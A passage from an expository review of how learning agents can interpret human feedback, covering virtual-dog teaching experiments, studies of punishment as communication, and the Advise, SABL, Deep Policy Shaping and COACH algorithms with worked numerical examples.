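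Learners that were better at maximising reward usually did worse at the task. Model-based learners succeeded less often than model-free ones in all three experiments. In 3a and 3b, optimistic learners also did worse than neutral ones. Optimistic learners explore more, so they are more likely to find the loop that yields the most reward. Neutral learners sometimes went home because they stuck with the first decent source of reward they found.

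Teachers did not reduce the praise that kept the loops going. In 3a, their feedback for the three correct steps before the house was nearly the same for reward maximisers and action-signalling learners (p = 0.86). Model-based learners, which were best at exploiting this feedback, got slightly more than model-free ones. In 3b, reward maximisers got slightly more for the steps nearest the house, and in 3c there was no detectable difference.

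### Did the teachers overlook the loop?

One objection is that participants were trying to provide incentives but did it badly. Ho and colleagues call positive reward cycles a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. If specialists overlook these cycles, online workers could easily do so too, in which case premise 2 fails.

Experiment 3 partly answers this objection. Participants did not need to foresee the cycle, because they could see the dog turn back from the door day after day, and they had a reason to stop it. But they may have thought the dog was confused rather than greedy for praise, and a natural way to help a confused dog is to praise the right steps more warmly. That would reinforce the cycle, and it might explain why the most exploitative learners received slightly more praise.

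The analysis also has a gap, because Ho and colleagues compared the praise for correct steps across learners but did not report the same comparison for punishments, which are the other way to break a cycle. Some teachers may have noticed the problem and punished more harshly, but if so, it was usually not enough.

Alternatively, people may think of dogs as reward maximisers with very short horizons. Such a dog would never walk through a garden to earn praise four steps later, so its teacher could ignore cycles too. In their conference report, Ho and colleagues point out that the two models make the same predictions when the learner ignores future feedback. TAMER, an algorithm of this kind, avoids cycles without inferring anything about the trainer's intentions. The preference answers count against this explanation, since most participants thought that a dog would accept two scoldings to get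 four praises. They do not rule it out, because a dog could like a sequence of events without planning to bring it about.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling teachers that the learner cares only about treats and will plan ahead to get more. If the cycles disappeared, the original teachers probably expected a different kind of learner. If the cycles remained, people are probably poor at designing incentives. Ho and colleagues leave open whether some contexts would lead people to teach in this way.

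For someone building a learning algorithm, the effect of the feedback matters more than what the teachers meant by it. Their feedback misled learners that maximised it over the long run, but worked well for learners that took it as evidence about which steps were correct.

### Beyond virtual dogs

All these results come from one small grid, which Ho and colleagues designed so that a sensible way of signalling would create a cycle. The results show what people do when the two kinds of teaching conflict, but not how often that happens elsewhere. The participants were online workers who knew that the dogs and Alex weren't real. Experiment 3c changed the story but kept the grid, so it extends the finding to another kind of learner, but not another kind of task.

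Using dogs may have made the test harder for the communication hypothesis. Ho and colleagues chose them because people are familiar with dogs but unlikely to think they have sophisticated minds. If people send messages even to a dog, they should be at least as ready to send them to a child. But many owners talk to their dogs, so it is unclear how much harder this choice made the test.

The net reward from cycles may also shrink with time. In Experiment 2b, after seven days of perfect performance, feedback on the six-step loop added up to 0.19, no longer distinguishable from zero. Other loops could still have given a net reward, however, and a reward maximiser would not have reached seven perfect days.

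Ho and colleagues suggest that real dogs and children probably do interpret feedback as communication, since otherwise people would be very bad at teaching them. They cite evidence that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody in these experiments taught a real learner. Ho and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

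### Why a learner should look for the message

Ho and colleagues argue in *Social is special* that a learner should treat praise differently from food it finds by itself, even though animals already learn well from reward. A teacher, unlike a berry bush, often knows what the learner should do next, and a learner that only maximises the teacher's rewards does not use that knowledge.

They call the standard approach "reward feedback", in which the learner treats praise as one more good thing to obtain. Under "value feedback", the learner takes praise as information about how valuable the action is, and adopts that value directly. Suppose someone wants a pigeon to cross its cage and peck a button, and feeds it for each step towards the button. Under reward feedback, stepping away becomes attractive too, because the pigeon can then earn food by stepping back. To prevent this, the trainer has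 to work out how much to punish each wrong move at every point along the way, and watch for them all. This work grows with the length of the task. Under value feedback, the pigeon takes the food as a sign that it is getting closer to something good, and the trainer can ignore its other moves.

Value feedback also keeps working after the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares for the praise, she has no reason to continue once he leaves the room. But if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she has no reason to change her mind when it stops, and she may keep sharing long enough to find out that it brings her friends. The fading praise described in the previous section would therefore do little harm to a learner who interprets praise this way.

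A learner who treats rewards and punishments as messages can draw conclusions about actions nobody has commented on. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny knife, and his mother scolds him. If he learns only that climbing on the chair leads to scolding, he learns nothing about the counter. But if he asks why she scolded him, he can see that the chair, the counter and the knife belong to one plan, and infer that something later in the plan is bad. Similarly, if he knows that his mother praises only the best option, he can infer from her praise for one action that the alternatives are no better.

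A learner can sometimes go further and adopt the teacher's tastes. Ho and colleagues call this "reward update". They cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who were offered it without a reward or did not encounter it in the study. If they had been eating it only for the rewards, they should have gone back to their old habits.

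Most of the supporting evidence is less direct, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with rewards and punishments. Much of it comes from studies of imitation. For example, eighteen-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something will carry out the action the adult intended. Ho and colleagues also note that there is little evidence that other animals teach by reward and punishment, even though they learn well from both. They think this is because such teaching is useful only when the learner can work out what the teacher means, but they concede that good examples may be hard to detect in the wild.

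This argument depends on the teacher being worth learning from. A learner that adopts the values of a mistaken or selfish teacher may be worse off than one that only responds to incentives, because it will keep following the bad advice after the teacher is gone.

*Social is special* also differs slightly from the 2019 model in what feedback conveys. In *Social is special*, it conveys how valuable an action is, while in the 2019 model it conveys whether the action belongs to the target policy. At the garden gate, the long path has a value of 6, so a teacher reporting values might mildly praise the dog for taking it. A teacher marking correct actions would scold the dog, because the target policy is to take the short path.

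### Punishment between people

Later work has studied whether people also treat punishing each other as a form of communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it got a message across, and in some situations preferred it. People also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected offenders to learn more when the message was easier to infer. These expectations are hard to explain if people see punishment purely as a deterrent, because a harmless punishment should then have no effect. However, the experiments do not show that harmless punishments change behaviour, only that people expect them to.

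The same caution applies to Mott and Solomon (2025), whose *Undoing harm* distinguishes punishments directed at the person, which aim to hurt, from punishments directed at the action. When an offender mistook one kind for the other, participants predicted the offender's future behaviour from the kind the offender believed it was, not the kind it actually was.

People do not punish only to communicate. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which victims were more satisfied with a punishment if the offender understood the reason for it, but also note evidence of punishment with no communicative purpose. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) reports one such experiment, in which people could spend their own money to punish somebody for unfair behaviour in an economic game. They did so even when the target would never find out about the punishment,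 so they could not have been sending a message. They punished more often and more heavily when the target would find out, which suggests that communication was also a motive, although some people may have wanted the target to know in order to hurt their feelings.

The recipient also has to believe the message. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, reports that players in economic games typically do not cooperate more after someone punishes them, and suggests that their response depends on the motives they attribute to the punisher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, tested this idea with 358 people, who read about invented societies in which an authority responds to an unfamiliar act such as "daxing". Readers generally judged the act more wrong if the authority punished it than if the authority let it pass. The effect was much weaker when the story described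 the authority as not particularly concerned with justice. Readers who already knew that the act was harmless concluded instead that the authority was unjust and biased.

Radkani and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model in which the observer jointly infers how wrong the act was and what the authority cares about. The action-signalling learner infers only what the teacher wants. It assumes the teacher is trying to teach, so it cannot conclude that a scolding came from spite or a bad mood.

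### Messages that ignore the learner's current behaviour

The claim that feedback is communication and the claim that it depends on the agent's policy can each be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both contradict the view that feedback is a fixed reward. For example, an employer might pay a bonus for punctuality only until the staff are reliably on time. The bonus depends on their current behaviour, but it is purely an incentive. In the basic action-signalling model, by contrast, feedback is a message, but its probability, P(f|s,a,π*), does not depend on the learner's current policy.

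The trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog study all wanted the same target policy, so this model cannot explain why they judged the same step differently. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in their conference report that the model does not explain diminishing praise either, and suggested adding to it the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has learned so far.

The omission can mislead a learner. Suppose the dog at the garden gate keeps trampling the flowers, and its trainer says "good dog" the first four times it takes the long path instead. If an action-signalling dog starts with a uniform prior and has not yet tried the short path, it now favours the long path over the short one by about 55 to 1. The trainer meant only that the long path was better than trampling the flowers. Once the dog takes the long path regularly, the trainer starts to scold it for doing so, but the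 first four scoldings only cancel the four praises. The dog can still learn to take the short path, though more slowly than if it had understood the early praise.

A message model can account for this by including π̂, the teacher's estimate of the learner's policy, so that it becomes P(f|s,a,π*,π̂). The dog could then interpret the early praise as "better than the flowerbed" and remain uncertain about the short path.

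People seem to make inferences of this kind about their own teachers. Ho and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others in which learners who believed that the teacher did not know their ability took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When learners believed that the teacher did know their ability, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests low expectations. Ho and colleagues propose that their model could capture this reversal if only a teacher who thinks the learner is competent were likely to criticise a correct action.

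## Feedback as a label of the optimal action

The label interpretation treats feedback as a "right" or "wrong" judgment, which may be mistaken, about whether the action just taken was the best one in that state.

### From counted labels to a probability

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right answer but that noise sometimes flips the label before it reaches the agent, as when the trainer hits the wrong key. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label arrives unflipped. At C = 0.5, the labels are random and carry no information.

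For each action in each state, the agent keeps one number, Δ(s,a), which is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that an action is as likely to be optimal as not. If the action is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C. If it is not optimal, these probabilities swap. One "right" and one "wrong" together are equally likely in both cases, so they cancel, and Bayes' rule leaves only the surplus:

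P(a is optimal in s) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and a surplus of two "right" labels, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each further "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. An action without labels stays at 0.5.

This formula judges every action separately, so several actions can be optimal at once. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a second version, which assumes that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind:

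π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j)

Here a "right" label for one action also counts against all the others. If the dog at the garden gate has two "right" labels for the short path and none for the other two routes, the three routes have weights of 16, 1 and 1, so the short path is optimal with probability 16/18, or 0.89. This is lower than the 0.94 for two routes because each route starts with a probability of a third instead of a half.

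Advise also learns from ordinary reward, such as points in a game. It does so with Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value for every action from these distributions many times over. The share of draws in which an action has the highest value is the agent's own estimate of the probability that this action is optimal. These shares form a second policy, π_R, and Advise multiplies the two:

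π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) · π_F(s,a)

Suppose the dog's own experience gives the flowerbed a probability of 0.2, the long path 0.5 and the short path 0.3. Two "right" labels for the short path multiply its probability by 16, and after all three are rescaled to sum to 1, the dog takes the short path with probability 0.87. In a state without labels, π_F is the same for every action, so the agent relies on its own experience. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities is correct if their errors are independent.

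### Simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for dying. A program replaced the trainer, using optimal actions that a person had marked beforehand. The researchers could therefore set both C and L, the probability that the trainer responds to an action at all.

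They compared Advise with three methods that first turn each label into a positive or negative number. Reward shaping adds this number to the game's own reward. Action biasing adds it to the estimated value of the action, but only when the agent is choosing what to do. With control sharing, the agent sometimes chooses its action using the feedback alone. The scores below cover 300 games, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. A score of 0 matches Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, and a negative score means the labels made the agent perform worse.

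| Method | Perfect labels (L = 1, C = 1) | Rare labels (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Unreliable labels (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Moderate labels (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

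(The published table pairs the headings for rare and unreliable labels with each other's values of L and C. The columns here follow the headings, which fit the paper's discussion of the results.)

Advise had the best score in six of the eight comparisons. Labels that are right 55% of the time contain almost no information, and Advise gave them almost no weight. With the same labels, control sharing did far worse in Pac-Man than an agent without a trainer.

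However, the comparison favours Advise in two ways. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, but tuned the other methods on perfect labels and kept those settings. The simulated trainer also made exactly the kind of random errors that Advise assumes. On the first point, the researchers argue that knowing C would not have told them how to set the other methods' parameters, which also depend on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three methods, with their old settings, had almost no effect.

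Underestimating C can waste good labels. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, Advise learned little faster than an agent without a trainer. An estimate of 1.0 helped in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a bad policy, especially when labels are rare.

Nobody knows a real trainer's C in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to estimate C during training by comparing each trainer's labels with the other trainers' labels and with what the agent has learned from reward. In an experiment with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the true values. A trainer who was wrong 80% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time,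 because the agent learned to reverse the labels.

### People with two buttons

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and then watched recorded games, pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". An agent later played 1,000 games, combining these labels with its own Q-learning. The researchers set C to 0.7 and used the formula that allows several good actions.

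The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of the actions. To find out what silence meant, the researchers had them judge the same games again, mirrored so that they would look new. This time, 13 people heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake, and the other 13 heard that it would take silence to mean that it could have done better. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games:

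| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated trainer, though Cederborg and colleagues had expected them to do worse. The simulated trainer had one winning policy and labelled every departure from it "bad", even moves that would also have won, while people approved of several ways to win.

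The reason the "silence means good" instructions produced worse labels is less clear, because the two sets of instructions also set different standards for a good move. People in the "silence means good" group were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure that it had taken the best action. People in the other group were to press "correct" whenever Pac-Man acted reasonably well. The stricter standard gave nearly the same scores as the simulated trainer, which also approved of only one action. So the most useful "correct" labels in this study probably meant "good enough" and not "optimal", which is tentative evidence against reading feedback strictly as a label of the optimal action. The published margins of error are only a few points, but they treat 30 learning runs with the same person's labels as independent samples, so they understate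 how much the results might differ with another 13 people.

Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. It learned better when it counted silence as "good", even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". One possible reason is that people naturally stay silent when they are satisfied. The researchers also found that an agent that received "good" for every move in the videos did better than one that received "bad" for every move, because the recorded games were much better than random play. Any rule that counted silence as approval would therefore have helped in this experiment.

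This study supports interpreting feedback as a label of the optimal action only for an agent whose behaviour does not change. The volunteers watched recorded games that the experimenters had played themselves, so they never saw an agent improve and had little reason to change their standards.

### Learning what silence means

Advise ignores silence, but SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, counts it as a third possible response, alongside reward and punishment. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing after a mistake. To a dog that knows this, a missing treat suggests a mistake. If the trainer only ever scolds, silence suggests that the dog acted correctly.

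SABL describes a trainer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the probability of misjudging an action. The other two, μ⁺ and μ⁻, are the probabilities of staying silent after an action the trainer considers correct or incorrect. They determine how likely each response is:

| Response | If the action was correct | If it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
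| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A trainer who usually rewards and rarely punishes might have ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. This trainer stays silent with probability 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one, so silence favours "incorrect" by about 6 to 1. Praise favours "correct" by 19 to 1. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

SABL must be given these numbers in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers how the trainer uses silence during training. Once praise and punishment have established the correct action in some states, the agent can estimate how often the trainer stays silent after correct and incorrect actions there, and use those rates to interpret silence in other states.

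Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, tested both algorithms online. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Rats came from 12 places around the edge, and the dog could run in four directions, one of which was correct each time. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones:

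| Strategy | Usually responds to | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct and incorrect actions | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Correct actions only | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Incorrect actions only | 6 |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 |

These proportions don't apply to people in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited dog trainers, who tended to use rewards. Among Mechanical Turk workers training the same dog, 85% of sessions were balanced.

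The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that average feedback as if it were reward. The dog learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the other two. This version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so its lead must have come from how it handled praise and punishment. One difference is that SABL counted only the last response to each action, which let people correct a mistake, while the reward algorithms added up every key press.

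The second study is better evidence for the value of silence, because both of its algorithms treated praise and punishment as labels. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions, while SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer, did so in 23%. Only 26 people completed at least one session. Most had experience with dogs, so many were probably reward-focused trainers, who give I-SABL the most silence to learn from.

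Misreading silence can be worse than ignoring it. In simulations by Loftin and colleagues, the agent had to identify which of 192 policies a trainer had in mind. With a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL needed about 69 steps on average, while SABL needed 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL assumed the trainer was punishment-focused, it failed in most runs because it treated every silence after a mistake as approval.

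The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, but some trainers changed theirs. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions began reward-focused and ended balanced. One participant praised every correct response at first, then only some of them as the dog improved. Another ignored early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones. For these trainers, the meaning of silence changed over time, and Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent this.

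The diminishing praise described earlier is a particular problem for this kind of learner. Suppose SABL correctly identifies the trainer above as reward-focused, and the trainer then stops praising a correct action because the dog has mastered it. Each silence counts against the action by about 6 to 1, so two silences outweigh one earlier praise. I-SABL could gradually revise its estimate of μ⁺, but it fits one value to the whole session, even though the trainer's μ⁺ changed partway through.

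### Labels for states that never recur

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot arm is almost never in exactly the same position twice, so nearly every state would have no labels, and Advise's formula would return 0.5. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) introduces Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the counts with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the probability that each action is optimal. The network's loss function allows for a proportion 1 − C of false labels. As in Advise, the agent multiplies these probabilities by its own policy.

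They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm, with a program providing the labels. Their main comparison averaged over 100 randomly chosen settings, because people who train robots can rarely tune the settings. When all labels were correct, Deep Policy Shaping did 16% better than the same agent without feedback and 11% better than DQN-TAMER, which combines TAMER's predicted feedback with reward. With 75% correct labels, the differences were not significant. With 60%, DQN-TAMER did 6% worse than the agent without feedback, while Deep Policy Shaping showed no significant loss. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account, also compares each algorithm at its best settings, where Deep Policy Shaping was significantly ahead of DQN-TAMER only with 75% correct labels.

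The network makes labels usable in much larger problems, but it keeps Advise's assumption about what they mean. It was tested only with a simulated trainer, whose standard for a good action never changed.

### When the trainer raises the standard

MacGlashan and colleagues list Advise and SABL among the algorithms that wrongly assume feedback is independent of the agent's policy. They were partly criticizing their own work, since six of SABL's seven authors also worked on the virtual-dog study. Such algorithms have the most trouble with a trainer who rewards improvement.

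The early praise that slowed down the action-signalling dog at the garden gate also slows down a dog that uses Advise. Suppose the trainer labels the flowerbed "wrong" six times, and labels the long path "right" the first five times the dog takes it. Once the dog takes the long path regularly, the trainer starts labelling it "wrong", much as people in the virtual-dog study scolded a dog that kept to its mediocre route. The dog has not yet tried the short path. With C = 0.8 and one optimal action, the labels alone give these probabilities:

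| Stage of training | Δ, flowerbed | Δ, long path | Δ, short path | P(long path is optimal) | P(short path is optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the early labels | −6 | 5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| After 3 "wrong" labels for the long path | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| After 5 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 7 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The dog needs seven "wrong" labels to become 94% sure of the short path. Without the early praise, it would have needed only two. "Right" labels for the short path would raise its confidence just as quickly, but a dog that acted on these labels alone would at first try the short path only about once in a thousand visits to the gate.

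Changing C does not reduce the number of labels needed for the dog to rate the two paths equally. A lower C would make the dog less certain and so more willing to try the short path, but it would still rate the paths equally only after the fifth "wrong".

The early labels are so persistent because Advise treats any disagreement between labels as the result of mistakes. If a trainer gives five "right" labels followed by five "wrong" ones, Advise has to treat the last five as errors if the long path is optimal and the first five as errors if it isn't. In fact, the trainer made no errors and had raised the standard. A human observer would infer this from the order of the labels, but Advise ignores their order.

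Estimating C during training makes this worse in one respect. The method of Yamagata and colleagues first estimates a consistency for each action in each state:

C = (P₁ · number of "right" labels + P₀ · number of "wrong" labels) / total number of labels

P₁ is the current probability that the action is optimal, and P₀ = 1 − P₁. With five labels of each kind, the estimate of C is 0.5 whatever P₁ is, so a trainer with a sensible plan appears to be labelling at random. The method then averages these estimates across states, so the agent would also give less weight to this trainer's labels in other states. Yamagata and colleagues allow C to drift over time, but this only helps the agent notice that a trainer has become more or less reliable, and the old labels still count.

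An anonymous reviewer raised this problem before Advise was published. The reviewer wrote that a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then for touching it and finally for pulling it, each time deliberately stopping the reward for the earlier step. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels only guide exploration, and that once the labels have drawn the agent to the right part of the task, what it has learned from reward should produce the right behaviour.

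This is a fair defence of Advise as they used it, in games with a score, but it doesn't apply to an agent that learns only from the trainer. Even with a score, the dog's own experience would have to favour the short path by more than 1,000 to 1 to outweigh the five early labels. The reviewer's trainer, who stops rewarding the earlier steps but never calls them "wrong", is also harder for Advise than the one at the gate. Advise ignores silence, so the surplus of "right" labels would never shrink.

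The agent could give labels less weight as they age, so that it follows the trainer's latest standard. But most old labels are still correct, and the agent would forget those too. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, in which the agent infers what kind of feedback it is getting and adapts to the trainer.

### Loops and slips

Despite this weakness, a learner that counts labels avoids the worst failure of treating feedback as reward, which is walking in circles to collect more of it. Like the action-signalling learner, it never adds up feedback along a route, so it has no incentive to repeat a positive reward cycle.

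In experiments by Griffith and colleagues, the reward-shaping agent could get stuck in such endless loops when labels were rare or inconsistent. In Frogger, they had to cut the reward for a "right" label to a single point to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent went back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close and drove it away.

Occasional slips also do little harm to labels, since one correct label cancels one mistaken one. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the explicit responses in their volunteer studies were errors, and 3.4% in one of their Mechanical Turk studies. At such rates, a few labels per action are usually enough. However, these rates come from a task with one correct direction and three equally useless ones, so trainers had no intermediate step to praise. In a task with such steps, many labels that look like slips could be deliberate,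 and they would accumulate on the same few actions instead of cancelling out.

Even then, a label learner is often only delayed. The dog at the gate gives up the long path once the trainer has called it "wrong" more often than "right", whereas a reward maximiser in a loop that yields net positive reward stays there as long as the trainer keeps giving the same feedback.

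## Feedback as an estimate of the advantage

A dog that counts labels would think a trainer who raises the standard is making mistakes. If feedback is an estimate of the advantage, the labels are consistent, because the trainer was comparing the long path with what the dog usually did at the time.

### From training habits to the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues start from three practices that behaviour analysts teach trainers. The first is diminishing returns. The second is differential feedback, which means praising or criticising an action more strongly the more it improves or worsens the learner's behaviour. The third is rewarding improvement, even when the improved action still falls short. According to an earlier version of their paper, differential feedback shows the learner which behaviours matter most, and rewarding improvement always gives the learner a direction to move in,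 even when there are too many possible policies to search.

They then show that a trainer who reported the advantage would have all three habits, and conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. If they are right, the agent can use the trainer's feedback in place of a critic's error, δ.

At the garden gate, the three routes have values of 0, 6 and 10, and an action's advantage is its value minus the value of standing at the gate, V:

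| What the dog usually does | V | Flowerbed | Long path | Short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the flowerbed | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes each route a third of the time | 5.33 | −5.33 | +0.67 | +4.67 |
| Always takes the long path | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the short path | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The long path scores +6 for a dog that always tramples the flowers and −4 for one that always takes the short path. A trainer who reports the advantage therefore rewards the long path when it is an improvement, then withdraws that approval as the dog's behavior gets better. The feedback turns negative when V rises above 6. For a dog that splits its trips between the flowerbed and the short path, this happens once it takes the short path more than 60% of the time. The trainer also gives differential feedback, since a dog that always tramples the flowers gets 10 for switching to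 the short path but only 6 for switching to the long one.

To see diminishing returns, suppose the dog takes the short path with probability q and the flowerbed otherwise. V is then 10q, and the short path's advantage is 10(1 − q). This advantage falls from 10 when q = 0 to 5 when q = 0.5, 1 when q = 0.9, and zero when q = 1. Any action's advantage is likewise zero when the agent always takes it. Once the whole policy is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative, so feedback that matches the advantage no longer includes praise.

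The argument makes the advantage a plausible candidate, but it has two gaps. First, professionals learn these habits, and the evidence that ordinary trainers share them is uneven. The virtual-dog study supports the idea that trainers reward improvement, and praise did fade in the longer experiments, but neither result shows that people scale their feedback to the size of the improvement. The steady group in the dog study also scolded a step that the dog always took, even though the advantage of such a step is zero.

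Second, other quantities would produce the same three habits. A trainer who scored each trip by how much better it was than the previous one would also reward improvement, give more for bigger improvements and stop praising a dog that had mastered the task. So would a trainer who reported the cube root of the advantage. The difference matters to the learner because the convergence proof covers only some of these trainers.

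### Deriving the update

Let ρ be the discounted reward an agent can expect from its starting state, and let θ stand for the parameters of its policy. A policy-gradient algorithm needs the gradient ∇ρ, the direction in which a small change in θ increases ρ fastest. This looks hard to calculate, because changing θ changes both what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the second effect needs no term of its own:

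∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) · Σₐ ∇π(s,a) · Q^π(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ of a visit. The proof applies the product rule to V = Σₐ π · Q, which gives one term for the change in π and one for the change in Q. Rewards and transitions don't depend on θ, so Q can change only through the value of the next state. Repeating this step for each later state leaves a sum over states of Σₐ ∇π · Q, weighted by d(s).

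The formula adds up all the actions in a state, but the dog takes only one per visit, and it takes its favourites most often. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for this. The agent can therefore make the following update after every step, where α is the step size and f is the feedback:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

This is the basic COACH update. If f equals Q, the average update points along ∇ρ. But f does not have to equal Q. MacGlashan and colleagues need only this condition:

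E[f] = Q^π(s,a) − v(s)

E[f] is the average feedback for the action, so individual responses can be noisy if the errors cancel. The term v(s) can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting it changes the average update by −v(s) · Σₐ ∇π(s,a), which is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Choosing v(s) = V^π(s) makes the average feedback equal to the advantage.

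This also explains why COACH needs no critic. A critic's estimates are poor until it has learned V from experience, but a trainer can supply the advantage from the first step, so the agent stores only its policy. Feedback of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so the trainer can stop responding once the dog behaves well, and the dog will not forget what it has learned.

The agent is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, and there may be a much better policy further away. The theorem of Sutton and colleagues requires bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. MacGlashan and colleagues used a fixed step size of 0.05 in their simulations, so the theorem applies to an idealised version of what they ran. Bahrpeyma lists COACH's guarantee as local convergence under the policy-gradient interpretation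 of feedback, which is weaker than a proof that the agent will find the best policy for the original task.

### One update at the gate

In those simulations, the agent stored a preference θ(s,a) for each action in each state and converted the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(s,a) = e^θ(s,a) / Σ_b e^θ(s,b)

With this policy, the COACH update changes the preference for the action just taken by α · f · (1 − π) and the preference for every other action by −α · f · π, where π is the probability of the action whose preference is being updated. Teaching material from McGill University (2022) gives the same rule for choices among actions with fixed average rewards.

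Suppose the dog takes the flowerbed with probability 0.8 and each path with probability 0.1. V is then 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The dog happens to take the long path, and the trainer responds with its exact advantage, 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. With α = 0.05, α · f is 0.22:

| Route | Preference before | Change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 2.079 | −0.176 | 0.800 | 0.753 |
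| Long path | 0 | +0.198 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Short path | 0 | −0.022 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The short path has also become slightly more likely, because its preference fell a little while the flowerbed's fell much further. Praising the long path, an intermediate improvement, therefore takes probability away from the flowerbed without making the short path, the best route, less likely. Advise, in contrast, counts praise for the long path as evidence against the short one.

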